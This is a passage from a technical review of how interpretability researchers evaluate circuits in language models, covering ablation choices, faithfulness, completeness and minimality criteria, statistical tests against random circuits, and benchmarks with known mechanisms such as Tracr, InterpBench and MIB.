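| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads and MLPs, neurons, or learned features |
| Component type | A node, a single edge between two nodes, or a whole path from input to output |
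| Value | Zero, mean, noise, or an activation from another prompt |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit does not specify |
| Direction | Ablate activations in a clean run, or restore them in a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

The component type matters because replacing a node's output changes the input to every later component that receives it, whereas replacing an edge changes the input to only one. Replacing a whole path is more precise still, but there are often too many paths to test, so Miller and colleagues left them out of their experiments.

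The direction of an intervention and the set of components it changes together determine what counts as a good result. In one test, researchers run the model on a corrupted prompt and check whether restoring the circuit's activations from the clean prompt brings performance back. In another, they run the clean prompt, ablate everything outside the circuit, and check whether performance survives. Both tests compare the result with the full model, but in the first, the restored signal can reach the output through connections outside the circuit. The second test blocks those routes if researchers ablate every edge outside the circuit.

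Miller and colleagues argue that scores are sensitive to all six choices. They varied three of them on published circuits: component type, value and token positions. Their main case was the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had mean-ablated the nodes outside the circuit, separately at each token position, and reported that the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference between the right and wrong names.

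Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. With edges and specific token positions, which Miller and colleagues consider the closest match to the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. Across all combinations, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. These differences did not come from a change in the zero point, because 0% always means that the model favors neither name.

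Smaller details also affected the score. It rose steadily with the number of reference prompts used to compute the mean. It also depended on whether logit differences were averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the intact model's. For example, suppose the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%.

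The scores of the other two circuits were no more stable. The circuit from a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions had a much better edge-level score with the mean than with resampling. The accuracy of the sports circuit fell to 0% under resampling, no better than with the whole model ablated. That circuit was only meant to locate where the model recalls the sport, so the result doesn't refute the original work, but it shows that the same set of connections can look useful or worthless depending on the replacement value.

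Testing a circuit at the level of edges can raise or lower its score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits for copying sequences in five Pythia models. It compared keeping only the edges a search algorithm had selected with keeping every outgoing edge of any component that had at least one selected edge. The second, looser test raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, whereas for the indirect object circuit the stricter edge-level test gave the higher score. Perhaps the extra edges help with copying but partly suppress the right name in the indirect object task. Because the difference can go in either direction, one can't correct for it by assuming that edge-level scores are always lower.

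### Finding a different circuit

Researchers use ablation to find circuits as well as to score them, so the replacement value can also change which circuit they find. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested this by restoring clean activations in a corrupted run. They corrupted the prompt either by adding noise to the key tokens or by replacing them with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" in place of "The Eiffel Tower".

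On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16, which earlier researchers had taken as evidence that the model retrieves facts there. With swapped tokens, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. On the indirect object task, the two methods flagged different attention heads. When Zhang and Nanda measured the probability of the right name, swapping tokens identified three of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, and noise identified two. Noise identified both negative name movers, but swapping identified only one.

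Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanism in addition to removing information. In clean runs, the heads that copy the answer gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. With swapped tokens, these heads behaved normally and attended to the other name, but with noise they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. They therefore recommend swapping tokens where possible, though they call the evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory. They didn't test the opposite procedure, putting corrupted activations into a clean run.

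Which tokens were swapped also mattered. Changing only the second mention of the repeated name missed most of the three heads that copy the answer, while changing the names in the opening clause found all three with almost every technique. A component shows up in this kind of test only if it carries something that differs between the two runs, which is also why the position-carrying connection disappeared under resampling.

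Swapping missed the negative name mover because probability cannot go below zero. In the corrupted run, the right name already had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a head that makes that name less likely could lower the average by at most 0.03. Both heads were visible with the logit difference, which can go below zero. Zhang and Nanda recommend that measure for this reason.

Even with a fixed procedure, the circuit can depend on the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from data and ask how much it would change with new data. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of ablating a typical edge had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. When the effect was estimated with a popular fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

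They then drew new samples from the same prompts, searched for a circuit each time, and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average index across three models and three tasks was 0.56, which is about what two circuits of 100 edges each would have if they shared 72 edges.

Changing only the replacement value had a similar effect in one comparison. Méloux and colleagues switched from the mean to activations from a corrupted prompt on the task of completing a later year, using a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. The overlap between the two circuits was 0.57. The share of inputs on which the circuit disagreed with the full model barely moved, from 19% to 20%, so the change in the circuit would not have been visible from that error rate alone.

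Some of this variation is less worrying than it looks. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts on which the indirect object circuit scored tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such values mostly come from dividing by a logit difference close to zero. If the right name's logit is 0.01 higher than the wrong name's in the intact model and 1.01 higher in the circuit, the circuit scores 10,100%, although the two differ by only one logit. In their experiments, the prompts with the most extreme scores tended to have smaller absolute gaps between circuit and model than other prompts did. They also found that a more principled way of scoring edges produced circuits that were about as stable across new samples as before, or more stable.

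They found no such remedy for changes in wording. The circuits they found in GPT-2 small for matching a verb to its subject fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. If the reference prompts mix templates from both groups, the average score may describe a circuit that the model doesn't use in full on any prompt.

### Comparing scores across papers

Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier works and found that no two matched on all six choices. Agreeing on a standard would remove a large source of differences between papers. Li and Janson's optimal ablation is a principled candidate, since it is the only kind of total ablation that does the least damage. But Redwood has reasons to prefer resampling, and agreeing on a standard wouldn't resolve disagreements about which question to ask. If everyone used optimal ablation, everyone's scores would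 miss M2 in the three-module example.

Naming the method isn't enough to standardize it either, because the same circuit could get different scores under two versions of "optimal ablation". *MIB* (2025), a shared benchmark for interpretability methods, trains the constants to lower the loss on the task's text, whereas Li and Janson train them to match the intact model's predictions. *MIB* also computes each component's constant in advance. Li and Janson train the constants together with the circuit, because the best value for one component depends on which others are ablated.

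The other response is to report several ablations and state what each one tests. For the indirect object circuit, a mean-ablation score supports the claim that its heads choose the right name once the model is going to produce a name. A zero-ablation score tests whether they also account for the model producing a name at all. Miller and colleagues favor this precision over a single correct method. Méloux and colleagues recommend also varying the intervention's strength and reporting how much the circuit changes across at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, well above the 0.56 they measured.

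Reporting several scores makes it more likely that two papers share a test, but it may not produce a ranking, since one circuit can do better under mean ablation and another under resampling. Publishing the losses behind each percentage also helps, because readers can then use simple arithmetic to put two results for the same model and task on a common floor, as with the 96% and 90% above. If the two tests required the circuit to compute different things, arithmetic can't correct for that, and someone has to run the model again.

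## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality of circuits

A circuit that passes an ablation test can do a task by itself, but the model may not rely on that circuit alone. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found this problem in the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small and proposed three criteria for judging circuits. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model, complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant to the task. Each criterion also has a formal definition, which doesn't always match the plain-language one.

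### The circuit and its algorithm

The prompts are made from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name on 99.3% of prompts, and the correct name's logit is 3.56 higher on average.

Wang and colleagues claim that the model finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. At the second "John", three duplicate token heads detect that the name has appeared before. Four induction heads detect the same thing by another route, using two heads that record which token came before each position. At the end of the prompt, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this information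 to turn the attention of three name mover heads away from "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers make "Mary" less likely. The remaining eight, the backup name movers, do little unless the regular name movers are missing.

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone by mean-ablating every other head, taking the means over reference prompts that contained three different names. A mean over the ordinary prompts would have preserved the information that one name is repeated.

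Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact throughout. The model can't do the task without MLPs. When they removed every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, which means the wrong name had a higher logit than the correct one. The circuit is therefore a hypothesis about which heads matter, and its scores don't measure how much the MLPs contribute.

### Faithfulness

Let $C(X)$ be the output on prompt $X$ when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit $C$, and let $f$ be the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. The circuit's performance is the average

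$$F(C) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[f(C(X);X)\big].$$

Faithfulness requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small, where $M$ is the whole model. For the 26-head circuit, the gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, hence the reported 87%.

Wang and colleagues also built a naive version of the circuit with half as many heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers, two induction heads and one duplicate token head. This smaller circuit was more faithful than the full one, with a gap of only 0.1, or about 3%.

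This is probably because the naive circuit's omissions offset one another. It leaves out two heads that lower the score and several that raise it. In another of the paper's tests, removing the two negative name movers from the full circuit raised its logit difference from 2.62 to 4.07, and also removing one induction head brought it back down to 3.33. (The starting value of 2.62 seems inconsistent with the gap of 0.46, which implies 3.10.)

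### Completeness

Faithfulness can't establish completeness even when nothing cancels. Wang and colleagues imagine a model $M$ with two identical parallel circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, combined by an OR, so the model succeeds if either circuit does. Let $F$ be 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then $F(M) = F(C_1) = 1$, so $C_1$ is perfectly faithful even though it is only half of what the model uses.

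The missing half shows up if we damage the circuit and the model in the same way. Completeness requires that, for every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small, where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit with $K$ removed. To test $C_1$, let $K$ be all of $C_1$. The circuit then has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has $C_2$ and scores 1. This gap, the incompleteness score, is as large as it can be. A hypothesis that named both circuits would have no gap for any $K$.

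A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues looked for subsets $K$ that produced a large gap in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random, removed whole classes of heads (such as all the name movers), and ran a greedy search that built $K$ one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible.

The random and class-wise subsets all gave small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. One of the subsets it found consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a head that records the previous token. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not tell from them what mechanism was missing.

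The first two searches were weak evidence anyway. If one subset in a thousand had a large gap, ten random draws would have about a 1% chance of including one. The definition covers every subset, so a single subset with a large gap makes a circuit incomplete. This circuit is therefore incomplete by its discoverers' own criterion, and they acknowledge that it fails the hardest tests.

Adding 13 heads to the naive circuit made the hypothesis more accurate about the kinds of damage a researcher would think to try first, but brought no clear improvement in the worst cases. Random and class-wise subsets were enough to show that the naive circuit was incomplete, because the damaged model did much better than the damaged circuit. But the greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

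### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, since these heads copy the answer to the output, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. The researchers called the eight with the largest effects "backup name movers".

Four of the backup heads behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two attend more to the repeated name. Some of the compensation also came from the negative name movers. They opposed the right answer less after the removal, and one began to support it.

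Researchers call this compensation self-repair, or the Hydra effect. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout causes it, as in Redwood's three-module example, but they say both the cause and the mechanism are unclear.

Self-repair makes it misleading to ablate components one at a time. Suppose a copying head adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds 1.8 only when the first head is ablated. Ablating the first head lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, and ablating the backup alone doesn't change it. A researcher who discarded every component with an effect below 0.5 would discard both heads, although removing them together lowers the logit difference by 2.0.

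Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, solves part of this problem. It measures a head's direct effect on the output by replacing what the head sends there while holding every other head at its original value. A backup head can't respond, so the first head in the example would show its full effect of 2.0. The backup would still show no effect, because it does nothing in the intact model. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers only by repeating the procedure after removing the regular ones, which requires knowing about the regular ones first.

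### Minimality

The whole model is trivially faithful and complete when treated as a circuit, so the third criterion is needed to exclude irrelevant parts. Minimality requires that for every component $v$ in the circuit, there is some subset $K$ of the other components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In other words, each component must matter after some other removal. In the OR example, taking one part out of $C_1$ changes nothing while $C_2$ is intact. If we first remove all of $C_2$, taking out the same part lowers the score from 1 to 0. The circuit containing both halves therefore passes.

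Minimality is easier to show than completeness, because one suitable $K$ per head is enough. Wang and colleagues found one for each of the 26 heads, counting effects as small as 1% of the model's logit difference. In one case, removing the fourth S-inhibition head when the other three were already gone lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24, a change equal to 22% of the model's logit difference. For two of the backup heads, the change was from 0.45 to 0.41, in a circuit that had already lost most of its performance.

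A head can also pass the minimality test if it lowers the logit difference, because the definition uses the absolute value of the change. For example, removing the third name mover after the other two raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

### Objections to the definitions

Niels and Iván, two participants in the MATS research training program, criticized all three definitions in a post on the forum LessWrong. Their main example is a model that adds the outputs of three nodes. One does the task perfectly, and the other two always output +1 and −1. These two cancel, but removing only one of them makes the answer wrong.

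The whole model passes all three criteria, and so does A alone. The minimality criterion applies to one node at a time, so it doesn't test whether the two constants could be removed together. Dividing the model more finely can also make a circuit minimal. The whole model is minimal if the two constants are separate nodes, but not if we treat them as one node, because removing that node has no effect.

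Completeness also gives a strange result in this example. A circuit made of A and the +1 node is incomplete because it gets the answer wrong, but removing the +1 node makes it complete. Niels and Iván point out that the completeness test is the same as the faithfulness test when $K$ is empty, so any unfaithful circuit is also incomplete. They also object that researchers only remove parts of the circuit during the test and never add any.

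This last objection seems slightly too strong, since the test does show that $C_1$ lacks something in the OR example. But a large gap doesn't show what to add, and the +1 node shows that the right correction may be to remove something instead.

The example also depends on zero ablation, which Niels and Iván assume for simplicity. Wang and colleagues use mean ablation, which would replace a node that always outputs +1 with its mean, also +1. Removing either constant would then change nothing, so neither would pass the minimality test.

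The problem can return if the two nodes vary. Suppose one outputs $z$ and the other $-z$, where $z$ is +5 or −5 at random. If one is mean-ablated, the other pushes the output 5 too high on half of the prompts and 5 too low on the rest. That would badly damage the circuit's accuracy but not its average logit difference, because the errors cancel. So the objection holds against the general definitions, but its effect on the indirect object results is uncertain.

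Niels and Iván are more neutral about backup heads. A circuit must include all of them to be complete, and they regard this requirement as a design decision with arguments on both sides. The choice seems to depend on what the hypothesis is for. A hypothesis about how the model handles ordinary prompts could reasonably leave out heads that barely contribute on those prompts. But a researcher who wants to disable a behavior needs to know about the backups, or the behavior may survive the removal of every component in the hypothesis.

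### Removing the circuit

Other researchers use "completeness" for a simpler test. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, follow earlier work by Samuel Marks and colleagues in removing the circuit and measuring what the rest of the model can still do:

$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}\,[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}.$$

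Here $m$ is the performance measure, $\overline{C}$ is everything outside the circuit, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the performance with every node ablated. The ideal score is 0, meaning that ablating the circuit does as much damage as ablating every node. Faithfulness has the same formula with $C$ in place of $\overline{C}$, and its ideal score is 1.

This is essentially the test that Wang and colleagues proposed, with $K$ set to the entire circuit. It takes far less compute than a search over subsets, and it detects the error in the OR example, since removing $C_1$ leaves $C_2$ working and gives a score of 1.

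The two meanings disagree when a backup shares a necessary part with the circuit. Consider a simplified version of the indirect object task in which the model needs the S-inhibition heads and at least one working group of copying heads, either the name movers or the backups:

$$\text{success} = \text{S-inhibition AND (name movers OR backups)}.$$

A researcher proposes a circuit with only the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. It succeeds alone, so its faithfulness is 1. Removing it from the model removes the S-inhibition heads, so the model fails and the completeness score is a perfect 0. The subset test, with $K$ as the name movers, removes only those heads from both the circuit and the model. The circuit then fails, but the model succeeds with the backups, so the incompleteness score is 1. The two definitions of completeness therefore give the same circuit the best and worst possible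 scores.

A circuit that passes the subset test for every $K$ also passes the removal test, because $K$ can be the whole circuit, and removing it must then leave little performance. The reverse doesn't hold, because a removal score near 0 shows only that the model needs something in the circuit. Some of the circuit's parts could still have substitutes.

### Circuits of neurons and features

Attention heads are large components, so more recent circuits often use single MLP neurons or latents from a feature dictionary. Many researchers preferred dictionaries because features can share neurons, which suggested that a circuit of neurons would have to be very large.

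Arora and colleagues found otherwise when they studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". Earlier comparisons had used the vector an MLP outputs. Using the activations of the neurons inside the MLP instead gave circuits about a hundred times smaller. With a better method of ranking neurons by their effect, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness (in the removal sense) on sentences held out from the search. These circuits matched those built from sparse autoencoder latents, without the reconstruction error that a dictionary introduces.

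A list of neurons leaves out the connections between them, which proved much harder to narrow down. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. Their circuits are also too big to interpret easily. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced 257 neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. Changing the activations in five of the groups changed the model's top answer. This shows that the selected neurons affect the answer, but not that an explanation based on those 23 accounts for what all 257 do.

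Circuits can be much smaller in a model designed for the purpose. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. They looked for a separate circuit for each of 16 predictions. For 15 of them, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the predicted word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median size was 12.

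One of these circuits shows why the removal test is still useful. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons reproduced 96% of the probability of "mirror". When Korznikov and colleagues removed only those three, 90.5% of the probability remained, which they attribute to redundant pathways. Removing 20 neurons still left 62.5%. By contrast, for "He washed his hands before sitting at the dinner", removing four neurons was enough to eliminate at least 80% of the probability of "table", but reproducing the prediction took 19.

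Feature circuits for harder grammatical tasks have scored much worse. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied sentences that start out ambiguous. In "After the politician signed the bill", the bill is the thing signed if a comma comes next, but the subject of a new clause if "was" comes next. "The guitarist knew the song" is ambiguous in a similar way. Hanna and Mueller found the dictionary features that most affected the model's choice and labeled them by hand.

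| Work | Model and task | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 26 attention heads | 87% |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, subject-verb agreement | About 200 neurons | Near 100% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Sparse five-layer model, single predictions | Median of 12 neurons | At least 95% |
| Hanna and Mueller | Pythia-70m, "signed the bill" | 65 features | 348% |
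| Hanna and Mueller | Pythia-70m, "knew the song" | 155 features | 20% |
| Hanna and Mueller | Gemma-2-2b, "signed the bill" | 182 features | 23% |
| Hanna and Mueller | Gemma-2-2b, "knew the song" | 179 features | 7% |

We can't rank the methods by these numbers, because the tasks, ablations and formulas all differ. Hanna and Mueller also helped the feature circuits somewhat by leaving every feature in the earliest layers intact, whether or not the circuit included it. They think the 348% arose because the circuit missed many features that favor the comma. They also computed a ratio for each prompt and then averaged the ratios, so a few near-zero denominators might have inflated the result.

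A circuit with a low score can still contain features that influence the model's behavior. Hanna and Mueller turned the features for subjects up and those for objects down, along with features that mark where a clause ends, and Pythia switched from preferring the comma to preferring "was". Changing the same number of random features had no such effect. The features they labeled therefore influence the choice, even though the circuits leave out most of the mechanism behind it.

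Getting close to 100% would have taken many hundreds of features for Pythia and more than a thousand for Gemma, too many to label by hand. When Hanna and Mueller had language models write the labels, the labels tended to describe the words a feature responded to and miss its grammatical role.

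## Testing circuits against chance and against known answers

A faithfulness score such as 87% means little without a comparison. If random sets of 26 attention heads typically kept 80% of GPT-2 small's logit difference on the indirect object task, Wang and colleagues' circuit would be unremarkable, but if random sets kept nothing, 87% would be good evidence that the circuit matters. Even then, we couldn't count the components the circuit misses, because nobody knows GPT-2 small's full mechanism. Researchers use statistical tests to compare circuits with random ones, and they build networks whose mechanism they already know to check for missing components.

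### Three properties of an ideal circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) starts with three properties of an ideal circuit: it performs as well as the model, the model can't do the task without it, and it has no redundant edges. The paper turns each property into a null hypothesis, a claim assumed true until the data make it implausible.

The equivalence test compares the circuit with the model on each input. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the null hypothesis is

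$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1,$$

which means that the circuit beats the model on between 40% and 60% of inputs.

The independence test removes the circuit and scores the rest of the model. Its null hypothesis is that these scores are statistically independent of the intact model's scores. Shi and colleagues measured the dependence between the two sets of scores, then shuffled one set among the inputs many times to see how much dependence would arise by chance.

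The minimality test requires an estimate of how much effect a useless edge has. To get one, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded how much the score changed, repeating this at least 1,000 times per circuit. The null hypothesis is that, in more than 90% of cases, removing a given edge of the real circuit changes the score more than removing one of these random edges does. If it is rejected for even one edge, the circuit fails the test.

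The tests covered six circuits, two from models that a compiler had built from known programs and four that researchers had found in trained models. The table gives the percentage of inputs on which each circuit did better than the model.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of "x" (compiled) | Pass by design | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | Pass by design | Pass | Pass |
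| Induction, two-layer model | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, four-layer model | Fail (10%) | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a later year, GPT-2 small | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |

The paper's caption describes a pass as a rejected null hypothesis, but for these three tests a pass means the data did not reject it. Shi and colleagues left the compiled circuits out of that calculation because they always tie with their models, and a test that counts wins can't handle ties.

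The indirect object circuit fails the minimality test here, although Wang and colleagues had shown that each of its 26 heads matters. The tests differ because Wang and colleagues could first remove other heads, which is how the backup heads passed, whereas Shi and colleagues removed one edge from an otherwise complete circuit. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of this circuit's edges, and about half of the edges in the later-year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. The documentation circuit passed even though it also had a few unnecessary edges. In that model the random edges had almost no effect, so even an edge with a tiny effect could differ noticeably from them.

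### What the tests show about coverage

Failing the equivalence test shows that a circuit differs from the model, but not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference was always 0.01 below the model's would never win, so it would fail completely. The earlier hypothesis that swapped the model's probabilities for "Paris" and "Lima" would win on one prompt and lose on the other, so it would pass despite large errors on both.

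Passing is also weak evidence when there is little data. Suppose a circuit would beat the model on 35% of all possible inputs, which is outside the tolerance. In a sample of 20, it would win about 7 times, while a circuit just inside the tolerance would win about 8 times. No test could reliably tell them apart. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests pass a circuit that should fail. The induction circuit passed the independence test on 40 sequences, and the test set for reversing a sequence contained only the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3.

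The independence test can also miss a perfect backup. In the OR example from the previous section, removing one of the two parallel circuits leaves the other, which scores 1 on every input. A constant is independent of everything, so the test would accept the removed circuit as the whole mechanism. Real logit differences vary between prompts, which makes this exact failure unlikely, but independence doesn't prove that none of the mechanism remains.

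### Comparison with random circuits

Shi and colleagues added two tests that are more lenient and compare a circuit with random ones. The null hypothesis is now that the circuit is no better than chance, so rejecting it supports the circuit. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reached a chosen size.

The circuits did much better than in the stricter tests. The indirect object and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The other two beat random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

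Beating random circuits may still be weak evidence of coverage. Suppose a task depends on a chain of ten edges. A random circuit that keeps each edge with probability one half has a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing the whole chain. Any hypothesis that includes the chain will therefore beat nearly every random circuit, even if the model has a second chain that the hypothesis misses. Shi and colleagues suggest a more informative comparison. If the hypothesized circuit is the model's whole mechanism, a random circuit should match its faithfulness only when the random circuit contains it. They found roughly this pattern, more clearly for induction than for the documentation task.

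Removing each of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, removing the documentation circuit no longer did distinctly more damage.

Removing the indirect object or later-year circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model when activations were replaced with values from matched prompts, but not when they were replaced with zeros. This may be because a fully ablated model behaves consistently, as if it had read the matched prompt, while a partly ablated one receives conflicting signals. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

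### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers need a network whose correct circuit they already know to count what a proposed circuit misses. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation on each position separately becomes an MLP, and one that selects positions and averages their values becomes an attention head. The compiler works out which steps depend on which, translates each step into ready-made weights, and arranges the results in layers. It also gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream.

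One of their programs computes the running proportion of "x", as in Miller and colleagues' example. An MLP marks each "x" with 1 and every other character with 0, and an attention head averages the marks up to each position. For "xacx" the outputs are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. Researchers therefore know the exact mechanism and the correct circuit for any given ablation method.

When the true circuit is known, researchers can count a search's errors directly. Suppose the true circuit has 20 edges and a search returns 25, of which 18 are correct. The search found 90% of the true edges (its recall), and 72% of the edges it returned are correct (its precision). A faithfulness score can't distinguish missed edges from wrongly included ones.

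Compiled networks are very different from trained ones, though. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a direction. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new networks to follow known circuits. Their collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified indirect object circuit.

The training relies on interchange interventions, which set a component to the value it has on a second input and check whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Gupta and colleagues first assign each step of the program to a component of the new network. If the input is "aaaa" and the component that marks each "x" is given its values from "xxxx", the output should become 1 at every position, and the training penalizes any other result.

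Components without an assigned step could still influence the output, so Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty, which applies when swapping the activation of an unassigned component changes the answer. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation input.

They then used these models to compare search methods. ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and discards those with little effect, beat a method that learns which components to keep, and the difference was much clearer than in earlier comparisons. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, did poorly in its basic form. A version that combines gradients from several points between the original and replacement values was competitive with ACDC.

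### Scores over a range of circuit sizes

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB*, compares search methods on four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and on one network trained to follow a known circuit. The tasks are indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each method ranks a model's edges, and the benchmark tests circuits of ten sizes, from the top 0.1% of edges to all of them. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

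$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's behavior is from the model's, so 0 is ideal. A circuit that omits the negative name movers and reaches 130% faithfulness scores better on CPR but worse on CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CMD for explaining a model's full algorithm, including for undesirable behavior, which makes CMD the more relevant score for coverage.

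Random rankings had a CMD of about 0.7. The improved version of edge attribution patching did best on average, with scores from 0.00 for arithmetic in Llama to 0.22 for the harder science questions.

These numbers mostly reflect large circuits. The integral gives equal weight to equal ranges of $k$, so circuits with fewer than 1% of the edges account for only 1% of the range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 1% of the edges and everything at 2% would still have a CMD of about 0.015. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 edges, and 1% of them, about 320, is more than most people could interpret. A CMD near zero therefore doesn't mean that a small circuit explains the behavior.

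On the network with a known circuit, *MIB* instead reports how often a method ranks a true edge above a false one. The best method scored 81%, where chance is 50%. Measuring the exact effect of each edge scored only 28%, although the same procedure had the best CMD on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. *MIB* suggests that the measurements may have used too few examples, and that the effects of edges measured one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

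A second part of the benchmark tests claims about what activations represent, such as whether an addition problem requires carrying a one. On these tests, sparse autoencoder latents did no better than individual neurons, and directions learned with supervision from the proposed algorithm did best.

In 2026, Arora and colleagues tested a new gradient-based method, RelP, on Llama 3.1. It had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. They took the other methods' scores from the original benchmark paper, so the result shows an improvement over the 2025 baselines but not necessarily over methods published since then.

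### When faithfulness is the training target

A high faithfulness score is less convincing if the search was trained to produce it. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a policy that removes edges from GPT-2 small. The reward favored small circuits and penalized those below a faithfulness target. Khadka warns that such a policy could exploit the reward without finding the real mechanism. The target was also easy to reach, because a filter had narrowed the 32,000 edges to 3,000 promising ones, and any large enough subset of those would reach it.

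He therefore ran three further checks on seven behaviors that the policy had not encountered in training. Earlier researchers had named 44 components for six of these behaviors, and the policy's circuits contained 42 of them. When he removed each circuit from the model, the faithfulness of what remained was between −0.05 and 0.04, where 0 is the score with every edge cut. Random subgraphs of the same size as the circuits scored about 0.

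The recovery result may be weaker than it looks. The circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges. If a component counts as recovered when the circuit keeps any of its edges, 700 edges chosen at random from the model would recover a component with 200 edges about 99% of the time. The comparison with random subgraphs shows that the particular edges matter, but those subgraphs are as easy to outperform as Shi and colleagues' random circuits.

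Khadka also compared the policy's circuits with a harder baseline, the same number of edges taken from the top of the filter's ranking. The policy's circuits were at least as faithful on nine of ten behaviors, but they weren't minimal. For predicting gendered pronouns, ACDC reached 94% faithfulness with 67 edges, while the policy, after some extra training on that behavior, reached 99% with 390.

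### From built networks to trained ones

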